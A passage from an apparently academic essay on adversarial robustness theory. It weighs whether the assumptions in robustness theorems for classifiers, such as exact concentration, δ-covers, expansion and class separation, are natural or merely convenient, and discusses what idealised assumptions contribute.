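Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, comes close to this limit. Proposition 1 of the paper concerns a finite set of labelled examples and a given classifier. Chu calls the set "exactly concentrated" with respect to the classifier if we can select at least a share 1 − δ of the examples (δ-coverage) such that the classifier gives every point within ε of a selected example that example's label (ε-immunity). The proposition states that the classifier is robust at distance ε on at least a share 1 − δ of the examples if and only if the set is exactly concentrated.

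The proof consists only of selecting all the examples on which the classifier is robust. If it is robust on seven of ten examples, the smallest possible δ is 0.3. The condition describes robustness on each example, and the conclusion counts those same examples. The conclusion also doesn't apply to new inputs, because "coverage" here means a share of the existing examples.

An equivalence can be informative. For example, a whole number is divisible by 3 if and only if the sum of its digits is, which is useful because adding digits is easier than dividing. Similarly, a classifier can be right under every change of size up to ε if and only if all valid inputs of different classes are more than 2ε apart, as with the tubes around class manifolds.

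This equivalence is explanatory because its condition depends only on the data, so we can look for evidence about the distances between classes before training a classifier. Checking exact concentration, by contrast, requires examining the classifier's answers around each example, which is the same work as checking its robustness. Chu acknowledges that finding the selected examples is NP-hard.

Proposition 1 still has some use as a link between other results. Chu shows that strong concentration guarantees exact concentration for a suitable classifier, and that exact concentration guarantees that at least one class is concentrated in Pal and colleagues' original sense. The paper's main results bound how much a loss can grow when the data change, and this objection doesn't apply to them.

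Gal and Smith's theorem has the same weakness if the set of transformations T contains every transformation their definition allows. Using a fixed list of transformations avoids this weakness.

### Applying the test

The table asks the six questions about five conditions from the theorems on robustness and accuracy.

| Question | Orbit coverage | δ-cover | Large-data limit | Expansion | Class separation |
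|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anything satisfy it? | Yes, two points on the spheres under rotations | Yes, for any bounded support | No finite training set | Yes, some normal distributions | Yes, the spheres |
| Do real data nearly satisfy it? | Not photographs under familiar transformations | Almost certainly not photographs | Nobody can measure how nearly | Limited evidence from generated images | Apparently, apart from a few images |
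| Can one check it independently? | Only if T doesn't depend on the labels | Partly, from distances between examples | No | Only with access to the whole distribution | A sample can refute it but not confirm it |
| Do small violations do small harm? | Yes, on average | Yes, for nearest neighbour | Unknown | One isolated group voids the guarantee | Yes, on average |
| Is it close to necessary? | Yes, if invariance is all we know | No | No | No | Yes, for perfect robustness |
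| Does it restate the conclusion? | Only if T is too large | No | No | No | No |

Class separation does best, and there is an independent reason to expect it. People can usually still name the object in a slightly altered photograph, so photographs of different things should rarely be almost identical. But class separation guarantees only that a robust classifier exists, and Richardson and Weiss's networks did not learn one. A theorem about a trained classifier needs a further condition, often coverage.

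How natural orbit coverage is depends on where T comes from. For molecules, the rotations come from physics, and a chemist can list them without knowing the labels. For photographs, shifts and rotations are natural but leave too many orbits for the data to cover. A T large enough to make coverage possible is hard to describe without using the labels, and using them makes the condition convenient rather than natural.

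A δ-cover is a natural condition when the data vary in only two or three known ways, such as the position and size of a part on a production line, because an engineer can photograph every combination at a suitable spacing. For photographs in general, it is only a convenient condition. In Musgrave's terms, it is a good domain assumption but a bad negligibility assumption.

The argument for expansion is that similar pictures form long chains, so no small group of cat photographs stands apart from the rest. This is plausible for common kinds of picture and less so for rare ones. If one input in a thousand belongs to a group with no neighbours outside it, that group doesn't expand and the theorem no longer applies. The actual harm would probably be small, since the rest of the class could still expand. A version of the theorem that allowed such exceptions would be more natural, just as strong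 concentration is more natural than a strict gap between classes.

The large-data limit is the most convenient of the five. It removes the need to count examples, but gives no way to tell whether a given training set is large enough.

Assuming more about the shape of the data can also greatly reduce the number of examples needed for coverage. Pal and colleagues construct a classifier for classes that lie near flat subspaces. They assume that every point of these subspaces is a weighted sum of training examples, where the weights can be negative. A subspace of 43 dimensions needs only 43 suitable examples for this, whereas the number in a δ-cover grows exponentially with the dimension. Nearly all the difficulty is then in justifying the assumption of flatness, which Pal and colleagues acknowledge real data might not satisfy.

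### What idealised assumptions are good for

A condition that fails this test can still belong in a good theorem. Mäki argues that many false assumptions serve to isolate one cause from others. For example, physicists ignore the air when they calculate how a body falls so that they can find out what gravity does by itself, without claiming that the air is absent.

Gal and Smith's theorem can be read the same way. It separates rejection through disagreement from acceptance through invariance, two mechanisms that are hard to tell apart in a trained network. It also led them to look in practice for holes in a dropout network's uncertainty.

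Ben-David concedes that a condition may inspire new methods even if it doesn't explain why the existing ones work. Roughgarden observes that naming a structure in the data often leads to algorithms that exploit it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's analysis of the balls around training examples led them to train on Voronoi cells instead.

An ideal is a useful target only if coming close to it brings most of the benefit. A heavy ball in thin air falls almost exactly as it would in a vacuum, but in high dimensions a nearly perfect classifier can be very different from a perfect one. Even if a classifier is wrong on only one point in a trillion on the inner of the two concentric spheres, the bound of Gilmer and colleagues implies that a random point on that sphere is, on average, at most about 0.31 from an error.

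A theorem is more useful if it states how much its guarantee weakens when its assumptions are not fully met. Under Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's condition for nearest neighbour, increasing δ by 0.02 reduces the perturbation the classifier can withstand by only 0.01. Gal and Smith's theorem doesn't state how much robustness a network loses if it is only nearly invariant or only nearly uncertain enough.
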